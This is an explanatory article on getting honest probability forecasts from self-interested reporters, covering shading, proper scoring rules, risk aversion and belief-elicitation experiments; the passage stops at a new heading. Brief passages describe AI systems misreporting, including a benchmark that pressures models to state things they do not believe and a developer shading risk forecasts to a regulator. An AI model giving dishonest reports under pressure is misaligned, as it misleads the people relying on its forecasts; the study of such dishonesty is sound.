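# Eliciting honest probability forecasts from people, firms and AI systems that gain by misreporting

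## What it means to shade a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, or how probability is distributed over a range of possible results. People ask for such forecasts when they have to make decisions under uncertainty, but the person best placed to give one often gains from a particular answer. For example, the contractor who knows a building site best also wants the contract, and the company that builds an AI system knows most about its dangers but wants to sell it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, meteorologists, statisticians and economists, and later computer scientists, have looked for ways to question, pay and check such people so that honesty is their best choice. The same problem now arises with AI systems themselves, which developers train to state how sure they are of an answer.

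*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the town park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will rent the hall if it is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the ceremony is held there.

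The mayor is the principal, the party who asks for the forecast and uses it, and the forecaster is the reporter. The forecaster's private estimate of the chance of rain is the belief, and the number given to the mayor is the report. The kickback is a stake, which is anything the reporter gains or loses from the forecast apart from a reward for forecasting well. To shade a forecast is to report a distribution that differs from one's belief because doing so benefits the reporter. For example, if the forecaster thinks rain has a 30% chance and the mayor's threshold is 50%, the forecaster can get the kickback by reporting 55%.

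Meteorologists call a gap between belief and report "hedging". The word is slightly misleading, since in ordinary English it means caution, whereas the mayor's forecaster would be hedging by overstating. Jolliffe and Stephenson use the term this way in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, and they also warn against calling the forecaster's belief the "true" probability. Two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same afternoon and both report honestly.

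### One distribution and five ways to bend it

Suppose a city asks a contractor when a new bridge will open. The contractor believes there is a 20% chance that it opens in the second year, 40% in the third, 20% in the fourth, 12% in the fifth and 8% in the sixth. If the city wants a single number, "year three" is an honest answer, because it is both the most likely year and the median. "About three and a half" is just as honest, because the expected value, the average of the possible years weighted by their probabilities, is 3.48. But if the lease on the old ferry runs out after year four, the city needs to know the chance that the bridge will still be closed then. That chance is 20%, which the city can work out from the full distribution but not from either single number.

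Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that forecasts should be probability distributions, and shows that asking for a "best" number without defining "best" can reward uninformed forecasts. In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process behind the prices and gave the true mean every day. Another always said 5, and a third always said 0.05. The one who always said 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error than the one who knew the process, and the one who always said 5 had the lowest average error relative to the forecast. A reporter who has a stake in the forecast and hasn't been told which number to give can choose whichever of the mean, the median and the most likely value suits that stake, and can defend the choice afterwards.

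A distribution closes that gap, but the contractor can still shade it in many ways. The table shows the contractor's belief and four shaded versions of it as percentages, using invented figures.

| Report | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief itself | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Centre moved a year earlier | 20 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
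| Late tail thinned | 0 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Spread narrowed | 0 | 5 | 55 | 30 | 7 | 3 |
| Spread widened | 10 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 12 |

The crude way to shade a forecast is to move its centre. A contractor who wants the job moves it earlier, and one who will earn a bonus for beating the schedule moves it later. This is fairly easy to catch, since after a handful of projects the city would notice that bridges open a year late on average.

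Thinning the tail is harder to catch. The most likely year and the median stay the same, but the reported chance of opening in year five or later falls from 20% to 4%, and one late bridge would not prove which figure was right. The rarer the bad event, the less likely the reporter is to be caught. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management were right, a shuttle could fly every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. The 24 flights before Challenger's last gave little evidence of which figure was right, because even with a 1 in 100 risk per flight, there is a 79% chance that 24 flights in a row will be safe. Near failures, such as eroded seals, were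 better evidence of the risk, but officials took them as a sign of how much safety margin they had.

A reporter can narrow or widen a forecast without changing its mean. The expected opening date is 3.48 years in both of those rows, as in the belief. A narrow spread makes the contractor appear to have the project under control. A wide one suits a reporter who wants the principal to delay a decision, or who wants to avoid looking wrong whatever happens.

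A forecaster can also shade a forecast by being vague. "We are working towards the third year, subject to site conditions" is consistent with every row of the table. Feynman quotes a NASA document in which the probability of mission success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0", and asks whether this means that the probability is close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Vagueness doesn't fit the definition of shading neatly, because the reporter has given no distribution to compare with their belief. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, still count it as dishonest. They retell the story of St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river without recognising him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away", he answered, and rowed on. He believed what he said, and it was true. On their account, honesty in speech means cooperating with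 the purpose of the exchange, which includes giving as much information as that purpose requires. The account seems right about Athanasius, but a principal who wants a forecast can deal with vagueness more simply by accepting only numbers.

### Honest, accurate, calibrated, informative

A probability report is honest if it equals the reporter's belief, whatever the outcome. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness: consistency, the match between forecast and judgment; quality, the match between forecast and observation; and value, the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. Honesty is what Murphy called consistency. It is separate from accuracy, calibration and informativeness, any of which can occur without honesty, and vice versa.

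Accuracy is closeness to what happens. A forecaster who doesn't know that the wind gauge has jammed will honestly report a calm day in a gale. A contractor who expects a disaster but dishonestly promises an early finish to win the job may turn out to be right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for AI systems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They add that a reporter with limited knowledge can always be honest but cannot always be right, so it is reasonable to demand honesty but only to hope for accuracy.

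Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 30% happen 30% of the time. Principals often use it as a test of honesty, but dishonest forecasts can pass. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives an example in which each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 80%. A forecaster who knows this and is honest forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, it rains on four of the five days given 80% and one of the five given 20%, so the honest forecaster passes. A forecaster who mixes some days from the two groups and reports 60% and 40% also passes, with rain on three of five days and two of five. A forecaster who exaggerates to 100% and 0% fails. Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes whose statistics stay stable over time, a reporter can pass in the long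 run by merging high and low forecasts in any way that makes each reported probability the average of the honest ones it replaces.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example, taken from the literature on persuasion, that shows why someone would shade a forecast. A judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, but not which ones, and convicts anyone who is more likely guilty than not. The prosecutor knows who is guilty. If the prosecutor discloses everything, the judge convicts 30 people. Instead, the prosecutor picks out the 30 guilty defendants and 29 innocent ones chosen at random, and tells the judge that 30 of these 59 are guilty. The judge then gives each of them a 51% chance of guilt and convicts all 59. That 51% is perfectly calibrated, but the prosecutor's own probability for each defendant was either 0% or 100%.

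Honest people can fail a calibration test too. A surveyor who sincerely assigns a 90% probability to claims that turn out to be true 70% of the time is badly calibrated.

Informativeness is how well a forecast distinguishes one case from another. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a forecaster who uses only long-term averages with an ideal one who uses all the current data. Both are equally calibrated and differ only in the information behind their forecasts. If the first forecaster knows only the long-term average, repeating it every day is honest too, but nearly useless for planning a picnic. It will also miss by more on most days, so a calibrated forecast isn't necessarily accurate. A forecast can also be accurate without being informative. A clinic that gives every patient a 0.1% chance of a rare disease is nearly right about 999 patients in 1,000, but its forecasts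 don't distinguish between any of them.

A dishonest report can be fully informative. If the contractor always names a date exactly one year earlier than it expects, and the city knows this, the city can add a year and lose nothing. Shading does harm when the principal cannot tell how large it is in a particular forecast. The principal also cannot rely on how definite a forecast looks. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) defines sharpness as how concentrated a forecast is, which is a property of the forecast alone, so a reporter can make a forecast as sharp as they like. The narrowed row in the table is sharper than the belief but contains no more information about bridges.

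### Shading and sincere overconfidence

A forecast is shaded only when it is deliberately misreported. Large projects, for example, run late and over budget too regularly for bad luck to be the whole explanation, and researchers have argued for decades about the other causes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* lists delusional thinking and honest mistakes among them, along with deception and the strategic manipulation of information. A trade report, PM Global's *APM warns strategic misrepresentation is undermining project success* (2026), distinguishes optimism bias, which can be genuine overconfidence, from strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberate.

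Shading and honest error need different remedies. A payment that makes honesty profitable removes the reason to shade. It does little for someone who already reports exactly what they believe, except give them a reason to study the question harder.

In practice, it is hard to tell a shaded forecast from one the forecaster sincerely believes. Feynman wrote that NASA management might have given its figure for the shuttle to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed it because of an almost incredible lack of communication with its own engineers. For the shuttle's main engines, an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 failures in 100 reasonable, NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA management said 1 in 100,000. Optimism rose roughly with each party's stake in the engines. Shading would produce this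 pattern, but so would a stake that gradually changed what people believed.

This second route poses a problem for the definition. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a woman, Suze, who wants so much for her friend to be happy that she notices only the good parts of his music and concludes that it is great. When she tells him so, her report matches her belief, so comparing the two won't reveal that her wish for his happiness distorted the belief itself. The paper also recounts an objection that Evans and others raised in 2021, that requiring an AI system to say only what it believes gives it an incentive to believe whatever it is useful to say.

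One way to look for shading is to change the forecaster's stake and see whether the forecast changes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this with AI models. It asks a model about a fact under a neutral prompt and, if the model answers consistently, treats the answer as its belief. It then asks again under a prompt that pressures the model to say something else. The gap between the two answers measures dishonesty, and the gap between the belief and the facts measures inaccuracy. The method depends on the neutral prompt not itself influencing the answer. People are at least assumed to have a belief that can be found, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that honesty is operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

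### A developer, a regulator and four questions

Suppose an AI developer believes there is a 30% chance that its next model will cross a risk threshold within a year. A regulator asks for that probability and, if the reported figure is 25% or more, takes action that costs the developer 10 million dollars. The developer would save that money by reporting 24% instead of its honest forecast of 30%.

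The answers to four questions determine how hard it is to get the developer to report the 30% honestly. The same questions apply equally to forecasts about bridges and weather.

If the regulator can see after a year whether the model crossed the threshold, it can use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the report and the outcome into a payment. Neyman gives the rise in the Earth's temperature over the whole twenty-first century as a case where the outcome is known far too late to use one.

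Reporters differ in how much they care what the principal decides. A hired forecaster with no ties to the hall cares only about the fee. The developer has 10 million dollars at stake in the decision, so any payment for accuracy has to compete with that sum.

Some reporters can affect the outcome they forecast. The mayor's forecaster cannot make it rain, but a contractor who has predicted a late finish can slow the work until the prediction comes true, and a developer who makes forecasts about its model also chooses how to train it. Rewarding these reporters for correct forecasts may reward them for causing the event.

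If there are other informed reporters, the principal can compare their reports, even if the outcome is never revealed. In the rare disease example, two doctors both know that 1 person in 1,000 has the disease. This is their common prior, the belief all reporters hold before any of them learns anything privately. Each doctor then runs a test on the same patient that comes up positive ten times as often in the sick as in the healthy. The result, which only that doctor sees, is a signal. A positive signal raises the doctor's belief that the patient is sick to about 1%. It also makes the doctor think the other test is somewhat more likely to have come up positive, and a principal who cannot check for the disease can base payments on that link.

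Each doctor's best report now depends on what the other doctor does, so the theory looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each party, that nobody gains by changing alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Similarly, honest reporting can be one of several equilibria.

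## Proper scoring rules and what they assume

Paying forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards misreporting, even in the easiest case, where the forecaster cares only about the fee and the principal will see the outcome. Under this obvious scheme, a forecaster who said 70% for sun gets 70 cents if the sun shines. Neyman gives the example of a forecaster who thinks tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. An honest report earns 54 cents on average (0.7 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10), while a report of 100% sun earns a dollar with probability 70%, or 70 cents on average. Each percentage point moved to sun adds a 70% chance of a cent and gives up only a 10% chance if it came from rain, or a 20% chance if it came from cloud, so the forecaster earns the most by reporting 100% sun.

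Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the search for a better score to the meteorologist Brier, who in 1950 wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Such a scoring rule is now called strictly proper, which means that whatever the reporter believes, reporting exactly that belief gives a better expected score than any other report. The expectation is calculated from the reporter's own belief (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). A rule is only weakly proper if no report beats the honest one but others may tie with it. A flat fee is weakly proper because every report earns the same.

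The table lists the three best-known strictly proper rules for a list of possible outcomes, along with the failed payment. In the formulas, q₁ to qₙ are the reported probabilities, q with the subscript y is the probability reported for the outcome that happened, and o is 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others. The last two columns show what Neyman's forecaster expects to get by reporting honestly and by claiming to be certain of sun.

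| Rule | Formula | Honest report | "100% sun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | q_y | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | Σ(qᵢ − oᵢ)² | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Log score | ln q_y | −0.80 | minus infinity |
| Spherical score | q_y / √(q₁² + … + qₙ²) | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The spherical score corrects the failed payment by dividing the stated probability by the Euclidean length of the full list of probabilities, which makes exaggeration unprofitable. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is usually written as (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is half the sum in the table. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

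When the forecast is about a quantity, such as an opening date or a rainfall total, these rules ignore how far off it was. A contractor who was certain of year three gets the same Brier score whether the bridge opens in year four or year nine. The continuous ranked probability score takes distance into account. It starts from F(x), the reported probability that the quantity will be x or less, and compares it with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y:

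CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the outcome is x or less and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score for the question "will it be x or less?" over every x. The bridge forecast uses whole years, so the integral becomes a sum. If the bridge opens in year four, the contractor's honest distribution from the previous section scores 0.45 years. A forecast that puts all its probability on year three scores 1 year, the distance between forecast and outcome. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, meteorologists use this score more than any other for forecasts of quantities.

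### What a lie costs

The Brier score is simple enough to check by hand. Let p be the reporter's belief that an event will happen and q the report, and let the principal pay one dollar minus the Brier score. The reporter gets 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, so the expected payment is

E(q) = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p + 2pq − q²

The derivative with respect to q is 2p − 2q. It is zero only at q = p, and since the second derivative is −2, that point is a maximum. Honesty therefore earns 1 − p + p². Subtracting the expected payment for any other report leaves

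E(p) − E(q) = p² − 2pq + q² = (q − p)²

Under the quadratic scoring rule, a lie reduces the expected payment by the square of its size times the maximum payment, whichever direction it goes in and whatever the forecaster believes. If the maximum payment is one dollar, a 30-point lie costs 9 cents on average, a 10-point lie costs 1 cent and a 1-point lie costs a hundredth of a cent. The AI developer from the previous section, who believes 30% and would like to say 24%, would lose 0.36% of the maximum payment on average. If the regulator offered a million dollars for a perfect forecast, that loss would be only $3,600, and the developer would still profit from lying if the effect on the regulator's decision were worth more than that.

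The same weakness affects every smooth proper rule, and it follows from a general theorem. A rule is strictly proper exactly when an honest reporter's expected score, plotted against the reporter's belief, forms a strictly convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards everywhere. The tangent to the curve at each report gives the payments for that report. McCarthy described all proper rules for a finite list of outcomes in this way in 1956. Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the description to outcomes of any kind in 2007.

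For the Brier payment, the curve is 1 − p + p², which is one dollar at either end and 75 cents in the middle. If the reporter says 40%, the expected payment lies on the tangent to the curve at 0.4. The tangent's height is 64 cents at the right edge, which is the payment if the event happens, and 84 cents at the left edge, which is the payment if it doesn't. Someone who believes 70% but says 40% expects 70 cents, the tangent's height at 0.7. An honest report would have an expected payment of 79 cents, the curve's height at the same point. The lie therefore costs 9 cents, which in dollars is the square of the 0.3 gap between belief and report.

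Each report fixes one payment for each of the two outcomes, so its expected payment is a straight-line function of the reporter's belief. Under a proper rule, an honest report always earns the highest expected payment available, so honest reporters' expected payments follow the upper edge of these lines, which is convex. Conversely, a strictly convex curve gives a proper rule if each report's payments are set by the curve's tangent at the reported probability. The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so reporting anything other than one's true belief lowers one's expected payment.

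Mathematicians call the gap between the curve and the tangent a Bregman divergence. The gap is tiny near the point of contact, so small lies cost little. Raising the payment multiplies the cost of every lie by the same factor, so a lie half the size still costs about a quarter as much. Neyman points out that the gap also measures the value of new information. Evidence that moves a reporter from 40% to 70% is worth an expected 9 cents to them, because they can expect the new report to earn that much more than the old one.

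### Tails and effort

Every strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize a given misreport, and they differ most for rare events. Suppose a space shuttle manager believes the engineers' estimate in Feynman's report, a 1 in 100 chance of failure, but reports the other figure there, 1 in 100,000. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this is about a hundredth of the penalty for reporting 60% when one believes 50%. Under the log score, it is nearly three times the penalty for that same 60% report. Neyman recommends the log score to a principal who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

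The next table shows how much the bridge contractor should expect to lose by misreporting the opening date in each of four ways instead of reporting it honestly. The scoring rules use different units, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Shaded report | Brier | Log | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre moved a year earlier | 0.134 | infinite | 0.261 |
| Late tail thinned | 0.023 | 0.187 | 0.047 |
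| Spread narrowed | 0.060 | 0.212 | 0.035 |
| Spread widened | 0.046 | 0.172 | 0.034 |

Thinning the late tail would hurt the city most, because its ferry lease runs out after year four. The Brier score penalises this lie the least of the four, less than half as much as narrowing the spread. The continuous ranked probability score penalises it more than narrowing. Under the log score, moving the centre carries an infinite expected penalty, because the shifted report gives year six no chance and the contractor thinks it has an 8% chance. No principal can collect an infinite fine, so anyone who pays real money by the log score has to forbid reports near 0% and 100%. In one experiment, the economists Palfrey and Wang confined reports to between 10% and 90%, which excludes the range where the log score is most useful.

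The choice of scoring rule also matters when forecasters are honest. Changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two forecasters with different flaws, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data can determine which is better. They advise choosing the rule to suit the decision the principal needs the forecast for.

A principal usually wants the reporter to do some work before answering, and proper rules differ greatly in how much they reward that work. Suppose a project has an even chance of success, and an analyst who studies it will revise that estimate to either 75% or 25%. Under a Brier payment with a maximum of 100 dollars, the analyst expects 75 dollars without the study and 81.25 with it, so the study is worth doing only if it costs less than 6.25 dollars. Suppose the principal instead pays 100 dollars if the report is on the correct side of 50% and nothing otherwise. The analyst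 then expects 50 dollars without the study and 75 with it, so the study is worth doing if it costs less than 25 dollars.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that a rule of this type is the best possible when payments have an upper and a lower limit and the reporter either makes the effort or doesn't. Its convex curve is a V with the point at the prior, the belief before any study. The principal can set it up knowing only the prior, without knowing what the study might find. The Brier payment can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, if the study would move the analyst's forecast only from 50% to 51% or 49%, it is worth 1 cent to the analyst under the Brier payment and 1 dollar under the V. But when the principal doesn't know the prior, Li and colleagues show that the quadratic (Brier) rule is within a constant factor of the best that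 a single rule can do.

The V-shaped rule has a serious drawback in that it is only weakly proper. An analyst who believes 75% expects to earn the same by reporting 60%, 75% or 90%, so the principal learns little more than which side of the prior the analyst is on. Li and colleagues fix this by adding a very small amount of a strictly proper rule, so that the honest report has the highest expected reward. But such a small difference in reward may not be enough to make people report precisely.

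Their paper was motivated by problems with student peer grading, in which students forecast the marks that teaching staff would give. Suppose a submission has ten criteria, the staff are equally likely to pass or fail each one, and a careful reading has a 10% chance of revealing the staff's mark on any one criterion. If the teacher averages ten V-shaped scores, one per criterion, reading carefully raises the student's expected score by 0.05 out of 1. If the student instead chooses one criterion for the teacher to score, reading carefully raises it by about 0.33, because the student has a 65% chance of learning the mark on at least one criterion.

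### Four premises

All of these results assume that the reporter is risk neutral, meaning that it maximises its expected payment. They also assume that the reporter has no other stake in the forecast, that it cannot influence the outcome, and that the principal will eventually observe the outcome. Later sections drop these last three assumptions. Risk neutrality fails for almost everybody, including reporters with no other stake in the forecast.

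Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give a simple case in which risk aversion leads to a dishonest forecast. An investor pays an analyst 100 dollars times one minus the Brier score, and the analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 dollars if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 dollars either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will give up the extra 6.25 dollars on average and report 50%.

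Most people would go only part of the way. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that for a yes-or-no event, a risk-averse reporter always reports something between 50% and their belief, and that the more risk-averse they are, the closer to 50% they get. For the log score they find an exact formula. Let the payment be b times the log score plus a constant, and suppose that the reporter's utility, the value they attach to an amount of money x, is −exp(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. The best report is then

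q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(1 + αb)))

If αb = 1, the reporter states the square root of the odds they believe. Someone who believes 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, reports odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%. Someone who believes 99% reports 91%. Cutting the payment to a tenth brings the report for a 90% belief back to 88%, but each lie then costs the reporter only a tenth as much in expected payment. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also show that scaling the payment up or down can leave the distortion unchanged for people whose aversion to risk depends on the size of a gamble relative to their wealth.

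With three or more outcomes, the reported probabilities are closer together than the forecaster's beliefs, which can overstate the chance of unlikely outcomes. Under the same formula, beliefs of 65%, 30% and 5% become reports of about 51%, 35% and 14%. A principal who takes such numbers at face value can end up preferring the worse of two prospects. Suppose a project makes money in two of three scenarios. If the forecaster thinks all three are equally likely, the honest report is also the best one for the forecaster, and the reported chance of failure is 33%. If the forecaster's beliefs are 67% and 1% for the two good scenarios and 32% for failure, the project is slightly safer, but the reported chance of failure is 38%. The principal might therefore start the project in the first case and drop it in the second.

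Savage thought assuming risk neutrality was tolerable if only moderate sums were involved. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller reply that experimental subjects are noticeably risk-averse even about small gambles. They also suggest that risk aversion may have hidden overreaction to news, because it would pull overreacting subjects' reports back towards the middle and make those subjects look better calibrated than they are.

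### Two repairs

One repair is to adjust the payment to the reporter's utility function. If u turns money into utility, the principal computes an ordinary proper score s and pays u⁻¹(s), the amount of money whose utility is s. For a reporter whose utility is the square root of money, the principal pays the square of the score. The analyst who believes 75% and reports it would then get 87.89 dollars if the project succeeds and 19.14 if it fails. The gap is wider than before, but the analyst's utility from each payment is now the ordinary Brier score, so honest reporting again maximizes expected utility.

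To do this the principal has to know u. Researchers can only estimate a person's aversion to risk, with error, and it can shift with the person's mood. There is a deeper objection as well. People seem to distort probabilities as well as amounts of money when they choose between gambles, treating small chances as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, proves that someone who does this will not report their belief even if the principal has the utility function exactly right. They will report the distorted figure, which Carvalho calls a decision weight. A standard formula for the distortion, due to Tversky and Kahneman, is

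W(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, a belief of 90% produces a report of 70%. To correct for this, Carvalho proposes first asking the person about events whose probabilities everybody knows, such as draws from an urn. The answers are used to work out the person's W, which then converts later reports back into beliefs. This seems feasible in a laboratory with a patient subject, but less feasible with a firm or a consultant who knows the method.

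The other fix is to pay in lottery tickets. The score becomes the chance of winning a fixed prize, so the only possible results are winning and not winning. Anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize to a worse one should then maximise the expected score, however much they dislike risk. Hossain and Okui turned this older idea into the binarized scoring rule in 2013. Someone who reports q wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. The principal can run the lottery without calculating these probabilities. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reporter wins if the event happens and q is above the smaller number, or if the event doesn't happen and q is below the larger one. The log score doesn't fit this scheme unless reports are limited, because it can fall to minus infinity, which can't be converted into a chance of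 winning.

An ordinary cash rule that works whatever the reporter's attitude to risk would let a principal avoid both repairs, but it can reveal at most whether a belief is above or below 50%. Liu and Saona's paper, dated 23 November 2026, shows this for reporters with the exponential utility function used above. Setting aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%, only two kinds of rule remain proper at every degree of risk aversion. One pays the same whatever the report. The other pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome that the reporter called more likely happens, and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't.

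If the principal does know how risk-averse the reporter is, Liu and Saona identify all the proper rules by replacing each payment s with exp(−θs), where θ is the degree of risk aversion. A rule is proper exactly when these transformed payments come from lines touching a concave curve from above, whereas in the old theorem the lines touch a convex curve from below. Liu and Saona also extend Li and colleagues' result about effort, showing that the best rule again amounts to a choice between two bets, one for reports below the prior and one for reports above it.

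Suppose the prior chance of success is 20% and payments can range from 0 to 100 dollars. A report below 20% pays 100 dollars if the project fails and nothing if it succeeds. A report above 20% pays 100 dollars if the project succeeds and, for a risk-neutral analyst, 75 dollars if it fails. For a risk-averse analyst who values a 50% chance of 100 dollars at only 41.50 dollars, the 75 dollars must be lowered to about 68. Reporting above 20% is the safer bet, so at 75 dollars this analyst would choose it even after learning nothing.

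Risk aversion can raise or lower the amount an analyst would pay for research. In the earlier example, where a study moves the analyst's probability from 50% to either 75% or 25%, a risk-neutral analyst would pay at most 25 dollars for the study. An analyst who values an even chance of 100 dollars at 41.50 dollars would pay up to 26.30 dollars, because the study makes the payment less uncertain as well as larger on average. For an extremely risk-averse analyst, the maximum falls towards zero.

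### What people do when they are paid this way

Laboratory experiments can test a scoring rule cleanly, because the experimenter can give people a probability and see whether they report it. In an early test, Hossain and Okui found that lottery payments under the binarized rule did better than cash payments under the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result with a different group of people using each method. The binarized rule soon became the standard choice in experimental economics.

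Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, then tested whether knowing the incentives made people more honest. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and were told the chance, such as 3 in 10, that the computer had picked the red one. They were asked how likely red was, with the correct answer still on the screen, for a chance to win 8 dollars. Each student did this ten times, and about 60 students did each version of the experiment. All of them read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. In one version they also saw the exact chance of winning with every possible answer, both if the computer had picked the red urn and if it had picked the blue one.

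The students who saw these numbers gave a false answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the correct answer was 50%, the numbers made hardly any difference. When it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, they raised the rate of false answers from 20.3% to 52.8%. False answers in the fully informed group were off by an average of 17 points, so they weren't accidental. Half of the uninformed students got all ten answers right, compared with 15% of the informed ones.

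Most of the extra false answers lay between the correct one and 50%. They made up 28.3% of the informed students' reports on the uneven questions and only 5.8% of the uninformed students'. The payoffs may explain this. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and says so wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Saying 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but a student who forgets that sees a loss of 5 points against a gain of 15. Some students explained afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

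Lottery payments were supposed to remove the pull towards 50%, on the theory that risk aversion caused it. The pull remained in this experiment, and the students' separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any answer. The share of false answers on the uneven questions fell to 39.8%, and the pull towards 50% disappeared. They estimate from these comparisons that about 38% of the false answers in the informed group would have happened anyway, about 25% came from failing to combine the two chances, and 37% came from something else about the incentives.

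Two further versions support the explanation. In one, students learned the payoffs only from feedback after each round, and false answers rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds. In the other, students were asked nothing about their beliefs and simply chose the pair they liked best from the list of payoff pairs. A large majority did not choose the pair that gave the best chance of winning. Explaining the ordinary quadratic rule, paid in cash, also raised false answers, from 25.6% to 39.2%.

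Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition that had found men more confident than women of winning a tournament. When participants were not given details of the incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 points higher than did women who had performed equally well. When participants were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, because the men's reports were closer to the centre.

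Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias. Their reanalysis checks the statistics but doesn't test whether other people would behave the same way. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under another common method, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

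The most direct challenge comes from Healy and Kagel's slides on experiments with teams. They report very little misreporting on easy questions under the binarized rule, even when participants could see the incentives. The messages that team members sent each other contained almost no talk of manipulation. On hard questions, people misreported because they were confused or made mistakes. Most people told the truth even under a payment rule that did not reward truth-telling. When Healy and Kagel repeated the Danz experiment, the result depended on how the screen presented the task. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered another repeat with new participants. It ran in October 2025 and was also meant to test other explanations for the bias.

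The size of the effect therefore remains in dispute, but both sides agree that many people tell the truth without seeing a payoff table. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research centre's summary of work by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that elaborate methods did not always produce better data than simple unpaid questions in an online comparison. Earlier studies mostly favoured payment, and Danz and colleagues cite several in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no payment.

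Danz and colleagues advise principals who use a scoring rule to state truthfully that honesty pays best and to describe the procedure in words, without a table of payoffs. Students who got the description with the two random numbers gave false answers 24.5% of the time, about as often as those who got no details. The advice suits students who have no reason to lie. But a firm with a financial stake in the answer will work out the payoff table itself, and in this experiment it would have found that misreporting by 10 points cost 8 cents.

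## Forecasters who care what is done with the forecast

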